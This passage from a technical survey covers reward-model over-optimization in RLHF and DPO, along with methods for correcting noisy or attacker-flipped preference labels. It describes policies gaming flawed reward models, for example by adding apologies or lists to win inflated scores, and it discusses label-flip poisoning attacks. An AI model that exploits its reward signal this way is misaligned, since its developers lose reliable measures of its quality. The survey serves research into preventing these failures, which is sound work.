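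More data of the same kind would not help. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows this more generally for reward models that cannot represent human preferences exactly. With unlimited data, such a model reaches its best approximation for the starting policy's responses, but that is generally not the best one for the responses the policy produces later.

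*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a real case in which a reward model accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy learned to include apologies to get the inflated scores, and it kept doing so until training collapsed.

A frozen reward model does not always fail like this. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) calibrated a judge on answers from four language models, froze it, and used it to train a fifth. Over the 25,600 answers sampled in each run, the judge's probabilities had a calibration error of 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a more conventional judge built on the same model. The average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. However, these tasks had answer keys, and a policy can probably exploit a reward model more easily where quality depends on helpfulness or tone.

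### Over-optimization without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO also suffers from over-optimization, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the TL;DR summaries, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each at seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with those in the dataset.

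With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference policy. When the penalty was weak, the best results came after only 25% of one pass over the data. The 2022 curve for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, though a quadratic in $d$ did about as well. The smallest model's win rate began to fall almost immediately, while the largest model's showed little or no decline with IPO.

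The cause is probably different. Like distillation on stored pairs, DPO constrains only the odds between compared responses, so probability can move to text that nobody has rated. Contradictory labels make this easier. If one label ranks A above B and another ranks B above A, the loss is lowest when the odds between them match those in the reference policy, even if the trained policy almost always produces a third response. When two annotators label the same pair, a single flipped label can create this contradiction.

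Dropping the external reward model does not remove over-optimization, and the usual training statistics do not show when to stop training. For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relation between the accuracy of the implicit reward and the policy's win rate. Over-optimization is also a risk when developers clean their labels with an external reward model and then run ordinary DPO on them.

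### How much optimization the labels can support

The curves of 2022 do not specify how far a policy can safely move for a given amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit from a simple model, in which the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the policy may move by a KL divergence of at most $K$, and the data contain $M$ comparisons, the average gain in true reward is at most

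$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first term limits how selective the policy can be. The second reflects how many responses the data provide any information about, since $M$ pairs contain at most $2M$ responses. Once $K$ exceeds the second term, moving further cannot raise this limit, but it still gives the policy more opportunity to exploit the reward model's errors.

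Because of the logarithm, extra data helps little. Ten times as many comparisons justify increasing $K$ by only about 2.3. With $p=1$, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by 10%.

To test the predicted growth with $M$, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They trained smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on between 600 and 300,000 of its labels. For each smaller model, they found the highest average gold reward that best-of-$n$ sampling reached with up to 8,192 responses per prompt. A constant plus a term proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97 to 99% of the variation in these peaks. For the smallest reward model, a straight line in $M$ explained only 57%.

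They repeated the test for the two smaller sizes with noisy labels, drawn from the Bradley-Terry model instead of always favoring the higher gold score. This changed 33.6% of the labels, and the curve still explained about 95 to 96% of the variation. But this noise never makes the wrong label more likely than the right one, so the result may not apply to labels biased towards longer responses. Noisy labels could also lower all the peaks without worsening the fit, because a good fit shows only that the peaks grow in the predicted way.

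The researchers did not train any policies. They tested best-of-$n$ sampling and a reweighting of sampled responses that approximates the ideal result of reinforcement learning. Their theory is still mildly encouraging for developers who want to replace a large set of suspect labels with a smaller trusted one, since the limit falls only slightly. The trusted set cannot be tiny, though, because reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance in the 2022 experiments.

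### Exposure in different uses

How easily a policy can exploit a flaw in a reward model depends on how developers use the model. Suppose the reference policy produces a strange kind of response once in 1,000 answers. These responses are worse than the others, but the reward model scores them 2 points higher and gives all the others the same score.

| Use of the reward model | How often the strange response matters |
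|---|---|
| Filtering stored pairs | in 0.2% of pairs |
| Distilling scores on stored pairs | in 0.2% of pairs, with a target margin of 2 |
| Choosing the best of 16 fresh samples | 1.6% of chosen responses |
| Choosing the best of 1,000 fresh samples | 63% of chosen responses |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty strength 0.5 | 5% of the final policy's responses |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty strength 0.2 | 96% of the final policy's responses |

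Filtering is the safest use because the reward model scores only stored responses, and each mistake affects one label. The policy may change a great deal during training, but the reward model never scores its new responses.

Distillation on stored pairs passes on the same few mistakes, along with their size. With a penalty strength of 0.2, a margin of 2 trains the policy to multiply the odds of the strange response by about 22,000, and this change may generalize to other prompts. According to the theorem of Fisch and colleagues, distillation over every possible pair would lead to the same policy as reinforcement learning, so the limited set of pairs protects the policy here, not the loss.

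When the reward model ranks fresh samples, the optimization pressure depends on the number of samples, $n$. Afrin and Shihab prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about the errors, the score of the chosen response overstates its quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\log n}$ on average, where $v$ bounds the spread of the errors, excluding any error shared by all responses to a prompt. If $v$ is the variance of normally distributed errors, the limit is 1.2 standard deviations for two samples, 2.4 for 16 and 3.7 for 1,000. Choosing between two samples is therefore fairly safe, but developers who repeatedly sample and train on the chosen responses add new pressure in every round.

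Online reinforcement learning is the most exposed to over-optimization, since the reward model keeps scoring new responses and every update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Eisenstein and colleagues found that online reinforcement learning led to much higher KL divergences than best-of-$n$ sampling, and that the score from a larger evaluation model sometimes fell while the training reward rose. None of these studies compares all the uses with the same reward model, so the order in the table rests mostly on reasoning about how each use works.

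### Ensembles

If reward models make different mistakes, a response that one model scores too high may not get an inflated score from the rest. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this with ensembles of five reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds. In one version of the data, the researchers mislabeled 25% of the pairs. They combined the models' scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Taking the lowest score follows the same idea as pessimistic distillation.

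With best-of-$n$ sampling, the ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single reward model by up to about 30% on clean labels and up to about 75% on noisy ones. The two cautious methods showed no over-optimization at up to 12,500 samples, but the plain average did over-optimize when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods also needed a KL penalty, but only with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the gains.

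This is the best evidence that ensembles help when labels are corrupted, but the errors were random. All five reward models would learn a consistent bias in the shared data.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and were less optimistic. Some flaws persisted even in their ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists, but after reinforcement learning against the ensemble, roughly half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length, although the preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. The reward models probably all extrapolated in the same way once the policy's outputs fell outside the range of their training data.

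*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar limit with grade-school mathematics problems. Using several evaluators made the reward smoother, but in long runs the reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, as also happened with a single evaluator.

Adding more reward models has limited value when their errors are correlated, which is also why Kohli's nine judges counted as only about two independent ones. Averaging the scores of five equally accurate reward models with independent errors cuts Afrin and Shihab's limit on overstatement by 55%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the limit falls by only 23%, and even an unlimited number of models would lower it by no more than 29% at that correlation.

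### Early stopping

Developers can also stop optimizing before the true reward falls. In the numerical case, the gain is 1.00 at 147 samples but shrinks to 0.66 at 60,000. A KL penalty has much the same effect as stopping early. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that it made the policy settle closer to its starting point, but did not improve the true reward at any given distance from it. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

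It is hard to know when to stop optimizing, because the reward model's own score does not show when quality has peaked. A second reward model may miss the peak too. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, and also with a general language model not trained on those data. The general model detected more cases in which quality fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. It would be better still to have trusted people rate a small sample of the policy's current responses, although they would have to do this repeatedly during training.

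### Retraining and the return of corruption

Retraining the reward model on the policy's latest responses deals with the cause of the problem more directly. The curve for reinforcement learning gives a rough forecast of the benefit. If developers divide a distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds, and the coefficients stay the same, the total true reward is

$$k\cdot\frac dk\left(\alpha-\beta\log\frac dk\right)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)+\beta d\log k$$

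With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$, the reward in a single round peaks at 1.8 at a distance of 4.5, then falls to 0.8 by a distance of 10. Four rounds covering the same total distance would reach a reward of 6.3. This is surely too optimistic, because the formula predicts further gains from every additional round, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton expect it to stop holding when the rounds become short.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, a gold reward model labeled new responses to 1,000 prompts, and they trained a new small reward model on the labels. After one round, policies with a KL divergence above about 200 had negative gold scores, lower than when they started. After four rounds, policies that restarted from the original model each round still had positive scores at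 that divergence. But the gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimization remained.

The best results came from training each reward model on the labels from all rounds so far and restarting the policy each time. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover once they had over-optimized, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Retraining the reward model therefore works better before a policy over-optimizes than afterward.

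The gold model supplied correct labels in every round, so this experiment does not test what happens when new labels are corrupted. Suppose an external reward model is trained on 20,000 trusted pairs, 2% of them mislabeled. Developers then retrain it three times, each time adding 10,000 pairs labeled by the original annotators, who are wrong on 20%. After the third round, 12.8% of the training labels are wrong, and the reward model is no longer independent of the annotators it was meant to check. If the errors favor long answers, the reward model learns to reward length, the policy writes longer responses, and the same annotators then judge those responses in the next round.

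Some methods avoid new labels altogether. Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model on the old pairs but weight each pair by how much more likely the current policy $\pi_i$ is to write the two responses than the original policy $\pi_1$ was:

$$w=\frac{\pi_i(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l\mid x)}$$

If the policy has become three times as likely to write each response in a pair, that pair counts nine times as much. In tests on summaries and chatbot answers, this weighting produced better policies than standard reinforcement learning or DPO. But when a few pairs carry most of the weight, one wrong label among them can do a lot of damage.

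Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the reward model to guide a search for responses that it scores wrongly. They start from the 5% of training pairs that it fits best, generate good responses that it scores too low and bad ones that it scores too high, and add these to its training data. The retrained reward model was more robust on average to misspellings, padding and similar changes, and about as accurate as before on ordinary pairs. But the original labels still determine which responses count as good. If the reward model has learned a systematic error from those labels, the pairs it fits best may include many mislabeled ones, and the new examples would reinforce the error.

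Developers who can collect only a few trusted labels could use some of them for the current policy's responses during training. This would keep the reward model up to date without returning to the suspect annotators, but the reward model would learn less from each round because it would have fewer labels.

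## Correcting noisy labels without an external model

An external reward model has its own biases, and a policy can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Developers would avoid both problems if they could correct labels using only the preference data and the policy.

The case for correcting noisy labels without an external model is strongest when labels flip at random. Random flips weaken the overall preference for one response over another but don't reverse it, so a developer who knows the flip rate can calculate the original preference. A policy trained on many similar pairs also learns mostly from the correct labels, so the developer can use its margins to identify suspect labels. In some experiments, policies trained with 30% of the labels flipped have outperformed ordinary DPO trained on the original labels.

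Researchers also have practical reasons for leaving out external models. Liang and colleagues object to the amount of compute that external language models require. In *PORT*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) add the risk that a reward model will misgeneralize, misjudging responses unlike those it learned from. The compute objection is weak when the model only scores stored pairs, which takes modest compute. Misgeneralization is a more serious risk, but it also applies to the policy's implicit reward, which is itself a learned score.

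### Losses that assume a flip rate

The simplest methods change the loss in the same way for every pair. Let $u$ be the policy's margin in favor of the recorded label and $\hat\varepsilon$ the flip rate that the developers assume. Label smoothing, which Eric Mitchell proposed for DPO in 2023 under the name conservative DPO (cDPO), gives some weight to the opposite label:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}}=-(1-\hat\varepsilon)\log\sigma(u)-\hat\varepsilon\log\sigma(-u)$$

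With one label and an assumed flip rate of 20%, the best margin is 1.39 instead of infinity. This limits how far a flipped label can move the policy.

Robust DPO (rDPO), which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan introduced in 2024, subtracts the opposite loss instead of adding it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}}=\frac{-(1-\hat\varepsilon)\log\sigma(u)+\hat\varepsilon\log\sigma(-u)}{1-2\hat\varepsilon}$$

If the assumed rate is right, the average of this loss over randomly flipped labels equals the DPO loss on clean labels.

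*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* reaches the same goal with a different formula, unbiased DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UDPO}}=-\log\frac{e^{u}+a}{e^{u}+1},\qquad a=\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{1-\hat\varepsilon}$$

Apart from a constant, this is the negative log-probability of the recorded label when a faithful choice flips with probability $\hat\varepsilon$.

In the earlier example, 90% of people prefer response A to response B and 20% of the labels flip, so 74% of the recorded labels favor A. With clean labels, the margin would be 2.20. The table compares the margins that minimize the three losses when the pair has many labels.

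| Assumed flip rate | cDPO | rDPO | Unbiased DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (plain DPO) | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 20% (correct) | 0.59 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 30% | 0.39 | no limit | no limit |

Label smoothing, the method cDPO uses, moves the margin away from the value that clean labels would give, even when the assumed flip rate is correct, because it shrinks a preference that the flips have already shrunk. Luo and colleagues gave both cDPO and rDPO the true flip rate, and their results are consistent with this. Averaged over flip rates of 10, 20 and 30%, cDPO won 36.8% of comparisons with a policy trained by DPO on clean labels, while plain DPO won 40.7% and rDPO won 45.3%.

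If the assumed noise rate is too low, the correction restores only part of the margin. If it is too high, both rDPO and unbiased DPO train toward too large a margin, and for this pair the margin has no limit once the assumed rate reaches 26%. Above 26%, unbiased DPO increases the margin less strongly because its loss levels off, while rDPO's keeps falling.

*Unbiased Alignment* nevertheless proves that overestimating the flip rate is safe, and recommends a value high enough to cover the likely noise. The proof assumes that people's true preferences are certain, in which case an unlimited margin is correct. On the example pair, assuming a rate of 30% turns a 90% preference into a certainty. Assuming a rate of 40% does the same to a sincere 60% to 40% split with no flipped labels.

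Unbiased DPO also depends on the policy's own ranking of the responses, although the only setting it adds is the flip rate. When the policy has a margin of 4 against a label, plain DPO gives that label a weight of 0.98, while unbiased DPO with an assumed flip rate of 20% gives it 0.05. The lower weight helps when the label is wrong, but if the policy has learned the wrong order, unbiased DPO downweights correct labels just as much.

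The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-3-1.7B, and GPT-5 compared each trained policy with its starting point. With 40% of the HH-RLHF labels flipped, the Llama policy won 85.6% of comparisons with unbiased DPO, 84.4% with rDPO and 69.8% with plain DPO. On summaries at the same flip rate, Dr.DPO won 82.9% and unbiased DPO 77.2%. Correcting for random flips clearly helped in these tests, but the choice among the better corrections mattered much less.

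### Estimating whether each label is right

A single flip rate cannot show which labels are wrong. RE-PO, the method of Cao and colleagues, estimates the probability $w$ that each label is correct from the policy's margin and the annotator's reliability $\eta$:

$$w=\sigma\!\left(u+\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\right)$$

This is the earlier soft label based on both sources, with the policy's margin replacing the external reward model's. Training alternates between updating the policy with the soft labels $w$ and setting each annotator's reliability to the average $w$ of that annotator's labels.

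Before training, the policy's margin is zero, so every pair from an annotator with an assumed reliability of 0.9 gets $w=0.9$, which amounts to label smoothing. If the policy later reaches a margin of 3 against one of those labels, $w$ falls to 0.31 and the update favors the opposite order. An external reward model could supply evidence against a label from the first step, while RE-PO has none until the policy learns it from the labels.

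With RE-PO, Cao and colleagues raised DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.5% to 35.5% for Mistral-7B, and from 40.8% to 44.1% for Llama-3-8B. These runs treated all labels as coming from one annotator. On MultiPref, where RE-PO could estimate the reliability of each of 227 annotators, the gains were 3.0 and 4.4 points.

They also prove that the estimated reliabilities converge to the true ones if the policy's preference probabilities are already perfectly calibrated. That assumption removes most of the problem, and they acknowledge that RE-PO might fail with a badly misaligned starting model. In a test with a small Qwen model, the estimates closely followed the true reliabilities as the researchers added noise. But if most annotators shared a bias, those who resisted it would look unreliable.

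ROPO, by Liang and colleagues, combines a loss that reduces the influence of uncertain pairs with repeated filtering. It then samples responses to make up for information lost with the discarded prompts. It outperformed its baselines under random flips and four kinds of more practical noise, and its advantage was larger at higher noise rates.

### PLC-DPO and the policy's own margin

PLC-DPO, published in August 2026, relies on the policy's own margin more heavily than RE-PO does, since it has no estimates of annotator reliability. It assigns each label weights for three states: clean, flipped and tied. To do so, it first standardizes the margin in favor of the label, using a running mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$:

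$$z=\frac{u-\mu}{s}$$

Each state then receives a score, where the constants $\pi^0$ are starting weights and the temperatures $\tau$ control how sharply the scores change:

$$\ell_{\text{clean}}=\log\pi^0_{\text{clean}}+\frac{z}{\tau_{\text{dir}}},\qquad \ell_{\text{flip}}=\log\pi^0_{\text{flip}}-\frac{z}{\tau_{\text{dir}}},\qquad \ell_{\text{tie}}=\log\pi^0_{\text{tie}}-\frac{|z|}{\tau_{\text{tie}}}$$

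A softmax converts the scores into weights $q$ on three losses: the DPO loss, the DPO loss with the responses swapped, and a tie loss, $\log(1+e^{|u|})$, which pulls the margin towards zero. Each update treats the weights as fixed, so the policy cannot reduce its loss simply by reclassifying a pair.

Finally, PLC-DPO blends the result with plain DPO. The share of the corrected loss is $\gamma C$, where $\gamma$ rises after the warm-up and $C$ measures how clearly one state dominates:

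$$C=\left(\frac{\max q-\tfrac13}{\tfrac23}\right)^{\kappa}$$

Suppose the starting weights are equal, the temperatures and $\kappa$ are 1, and a pair's margin is 1.5 standard deviations below the mean. The weights then become 91% for flipped and about 5% each for clean and tied, and $C$ is 0.86.

A margin below the mean can still be positive. If the running mean is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.5, this pair has a margin of 0.25, so the policy agrees with its label. With $\gamma=1$, PLC-DPO still pushes the policy away from the label with a force of 0.39, while plain DPO would push it towards the label with a force of 0.44. The method may therefore work partly by slowing training in general, which may be one reason Luo and colleagues found that its corrections were no more concentrated on flipped pairs than would be expected by chance.

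The test with 20% random flips in *PLC-DPO* showed that the margins still carry some information about which labels are wrong. On 8,000 held-out UltraFeedback pairs without added flips, Skywork, an external reward model, also contradicted the label more often for pairs with higher flip weights. Extending the warm-up from 7% to 30% of training barely changed how well the weights identified flips.

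Across 57 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark, PLC-DPO won an average of 60.5% of comparisons with plain DPO. The next-best method, listed as rDPO, won 55.5%. The paper cites a work on length bias for rDPO, so this baseline may not be the debiased loss described above.

None of the 57 combinations included added flips, and the average hides large differences between datasets.

| Training data | PLC-DPO | rDPO as listed | ROPO |
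|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 60.7 | 45.4 | 59.6 |
| HH-Golden | 74.3 | 78.9 | 39.0 |
| Nectar | 50.6 | 49.2 | 34.6 |
| ORPO mixture | 50.2 | 48.1 | 48.9 |
| **All 57 combinations** | **60.5** | **55.5** | **46.7** |

PLC-DPO had almost no advantage over DPO on Nectar and the ORPO mixture, which are comparatively clean. When the researchers flipped 30% of the labels in these two datasets, its win rates over DPO trained on the same flipped labels rose to 72.3% and 69.5%. These results are much better evidence of robustness to flips than the headline average. ROPO did nearly as well, at 69.3% and 68.7%. But it had won only about a quarter of its comparisons on unaltered Nectar, so filtering can evidently hurt performance considerably when there is little noise to remove.

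Skywork was also the judge in most of these comparisons. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced it, the 7-billion-parameter policy's win rate over DPO fell from 61.4% to 56.8% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 76.9% to 61.3% on the 80 Vicuna prompts. PLC-DPO still came first, but ROPO was only a quarter of a point behind on AlpacaEval 2. It is therefore fairly clear that PLC-DPO helps, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

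### Correcting fewer labels

RW-DPO, which Luo and colleagues introduced in October 2026, leaves most labels alone. Each label has a reliability weight $w$, and its modeled probability is

$$w\,\sigma(u)+(1-w)\,\sigma(-u)$$

A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, a weight of 1/2 makes the label uninformative, and a weight of 0 reverses the label. A penalty on $-\log w$ keeps the weight at exactly 1 unless the policy contradicts the label by more than a chosen threshold. RW-DPO rescales the margins but does not subtract their mean, so it never penalizes a label that the policy supports.

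Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs, with three random seeds. On 2,000 prompts, they used Skywork to compare the results with those of DPO trained on the original labels.

| Share of labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| rDPO with the true rate | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
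| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

The rise from 53.4% to 55.1% is consistent with no change, since the standard deviation between seeds was 2.9 points at the highest flip rate. The method's stability is still impressive, given that plain DPO loses more than 15 points.

It is less clear why this kind of correction works. RW-DPO flagged only 30 to 31% of the flipped labels, along with 11 to 13% of the unflipped ones, and it reduced the weight of flagged labels without reversing them. PLC-DPO made about three times as much correction and targeted it less accurately, yet reached nearly the same win rates. Both methods also beat DPO when no labels were flipped, so much of their benefit may come from limiting how strongly the policy fits any pair that is difficult for it.

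RW-DPO also needs a policy that has already learned something. After one pass over the data, it won 39.3% of comparisons with the two-pass clean baseline, about the same as PLC-DPO. The second pass made its flags more precise. RW-DPO's statistical guarantees cover only a linear model in which each label is either fully reliable or reversed, not these language-model runs.

### Weights for single tokens

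PORT, from November 2026, adjusts the influence of individual tokens, on the reasoning that a rejected response may contain good passages and a preferred one may contain errors. It ranks all the token probabilities in a batch from 0 to 1. If $F_{w,t}$ and $F_{l,t}$ are the ranks of the tokens at position $t$ in the preferred and rejected responses, the weight for that position is

$$w_t=\gamma\,e^{-\rho\,(F_{l,t}-F_{w,t})}$$

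The weight falls when the policy assigns a higher probability to the rejected token than to the preferred one. Zhu and colleagues used $\gamma=1.5$ and $\rho=0.3$, which keeps every weight between 1.11 and 2.02. A flipped label therefore still pushes every token in the wrong direction, and the largest weight is less than twice the smallest. The comparison also pairs tokens by position, although the tenth tokens of two responses may be unrelated.

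The results are surprisingly good for such a small adjustment. With 30% of labels randomly flipped on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 policy won 67.6% of its comparisons when trained with PORT and 56.8% when trained with DPO. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the figures were 53.6% and 46.3%, and a rival filtering method scored 53.8%. Because a typical weight is close to 1.5, PORT also acts like a larger $\beta$, which may account for some of its advantage over DPO.

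Zhu and colleagues derive their weights from a bound on how much noise can distort the gradient. They show that when flips are random and affect fewer than half the labels, the condition for guaranteed improvement fails near the start of training. Like RE-PO and RW-DPO, PORT is best supported once the policy can already tell the preferred response from the rejected one in most pairs.

### Flips chosen by an attacker

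An attacker can choose flips that do more damage than random ones. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) defend against such attacks in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* without trying to find the flipped labels. They study log-linear policies, in which each response has a fixed list of features and its log-probability depends linearly on them. If $v_i$ is the difference between the features of the two responses in pair $i$, flipping the label changes that pair's gradient by exactly $\beta v_i$.

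Developers can calculate the size of this change before training. Given an upper limit $K$ on the number of flips, the method Trim-K removes the $K$ pairs whose flips would cause the largest change. A softer version reduces their weight instead. The attacker can still flip other pairs, but each of those flips does less harm.

Trimming removes the pairs with the largest differences, which may also be the most informative. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs and the attacker can flip 50. Flipping a pair changes its gradient by 1 for the 50 most sensitive pairs and by at most 0.4 for the rest. Without trimming, the attack can shift the average gradient by at most 0.05. Trimming reduces the effect of the remaining flips to at most 0.021, but removing 50 clean pairs could itself shift the gradient by up to 0.07. The worst-case guarantee is therefore weaker than for plain DPO, although the actual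 harm from trimming may be much smaller. Yang and colleagues found that trimming helped most when the attack concentrated on high-impact pairs.

### Doubly robust preference optimization

Doubly robust preference optimization (DRPO) can use an external model without relying on it completely. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, train the policy to maximize the probability that its response beats one from the reference policy, which they assume also wrote the responses in the dataset. They estimate this probability with two components: a preference model $\hat g$ and an estimate $\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}$ of the reference policy. If $Z$ is 1 when the label favors $y_1$ and 0 otherwise, each pair contributes

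$$\frac12\sum_{a=1}^{2}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat g(x,y,y_a)\big]+\frac12\left(\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right)\big(Z-\hat g(x,y_1,y_2)\big)$$

The left part is the preference model's prediction, and the right part corrects it using the recorded labels. With enough data, the estimate converges to the true value if either component is correct, as long as the policy never becomes vastly more likely than the reference policy to write any particular response.

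Suppose there are only two responses, A and B, the reference policy writes each half the time, and the new policy always writes A. If 90% of people prefer A to B, the new policy's true score is 70%, counting identical responses as half a win. A preference model that estimates the preference for A at only 60% predicts a score of 55%, and the correction from the labels adds the missing 15 points.

Now suppose the preference model is right about the 90%, but 20% of the labels have flipped at random. The labels then favor A only 74% of the time, so the correction subtracts 8 percentage points and the estimate falls from the true 70% to 62%. In the theorem, a preference model is correct if it matches the process that produced the labels, including its errors. An external reward model that disagrees with biased annotators is therefore misspecified, however accurately it ranks responses.

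DRPO therefore protects against a poor preference model or a poorly estimated reference policy, but not against corrupted labels. The experiments are consistent with this. On summaries, where the reference policy was misspecified, DRPO won 65.0% of comparisons with rDPO and 63.5% with cDPO. After training on HH-RLHF, whose labels are noisier, it only matched the robust DPO variants on general instructions.

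Xu and colleagues suggest that a preference model designed for noisy labels would improve the result. Judging by the example, this would not be enough, because the correction would still use the recorded labels. Developers could correct for random flips at a known rate by replacing $Z$ with $(Z-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which restores the 70%, but they would again need outside information to correct biased labels.

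### Gaps in the comparisons

None of the studies of RE-PO, unbiased DPO, PLC-DPO, RW-DPO and PORT includes a baseline in which an independently trained reward model checks the labels. PORT criticizes an earlier token-weighting method, TIS-DPO, for needing external reward models, but leaves it out of its comparisons. These studies show that developers can improve on plain DPO without an external model, but not whether one would help further.

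The tests also favor random corruption.

| Method | Evidence about the labels | Main corruption tested on language models |
|---|---|---|
| RE-PO | policy's margin, annotator's record | natural disagreement, random noise |
| Unbiased DPO | assumed flip rate, policy's margin | random flips |
| PLC-DPO | margin relative to the average | random flips, added ties |
| RW-DPO | strength of the policy's contradiction | random flips |
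| PORT | ranks of token probabilities | random flips, more flips on close pairs |

Zhu and colleagues describe flips on close pairs as systematic errors, but in their model the correct label remains more likely than the wrong one on every pair. With 40% random flips, PORT produced safe responses 53% of the time, compared with 38% for DPO. With margin-dependent noise, the figures were 49% and 38%. Neither test covers a bias that makes most labels of a particular kind wrong.

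Luo and colleagues tested label flips that follow an irrelevant feature, but only in their simulations with a linear model, where RW-DPO helped much less than with random flips. *PLC-DPO* acknowledges that its margins may be misleading when the policy and the reference policy share systematic errors.

### Conditions that favor each approach

Methods without an external model should do best when flipped labels are scattered, the starting policy is competent, and the dataset is large enough for correct labels to outnumber wrong ones in every important class of prompts. They are also the natural choice in specialized fields where no available reward model is reliable. If developers know the flip rate, a debiased loss may be enough. If they know who wrote each label, RE-PO can identify careless annotators. An external reward model can do this only if someone counts its disagreements with each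 annotator.

An external reward model may find more of the flipped labels than methods without one, even when the flips are random. Skywork contradicted 22.9% of the labels in *PLC-DPO*'s sample of UltraFeedback. If some of those labels were then flipped at random, it would contradict about 77% of the flipped labels and 23% of the rest. On its own UltraFeedback sample, RW-DPO flagged about 30% of the flipped labels and 12% of the rest. The external model would raise more false alarms but catch over twice as many flips, and could do so before the policy had trained on any of them. It is uncertain whether this would produce a better policy, since PLC-DPO and RW-DPO achieve good results without finding most of the flips.

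An external model has the clearest advantage when a bias or an attack has reversed most labels for one kind of response pair, because developers cannot detect this from the labels alone. If the model is too inaccurate on those pairs or shares the bias, adding it could make the problem worse, and developers would do better to collect a small set of trusted labels for the affected prompts.
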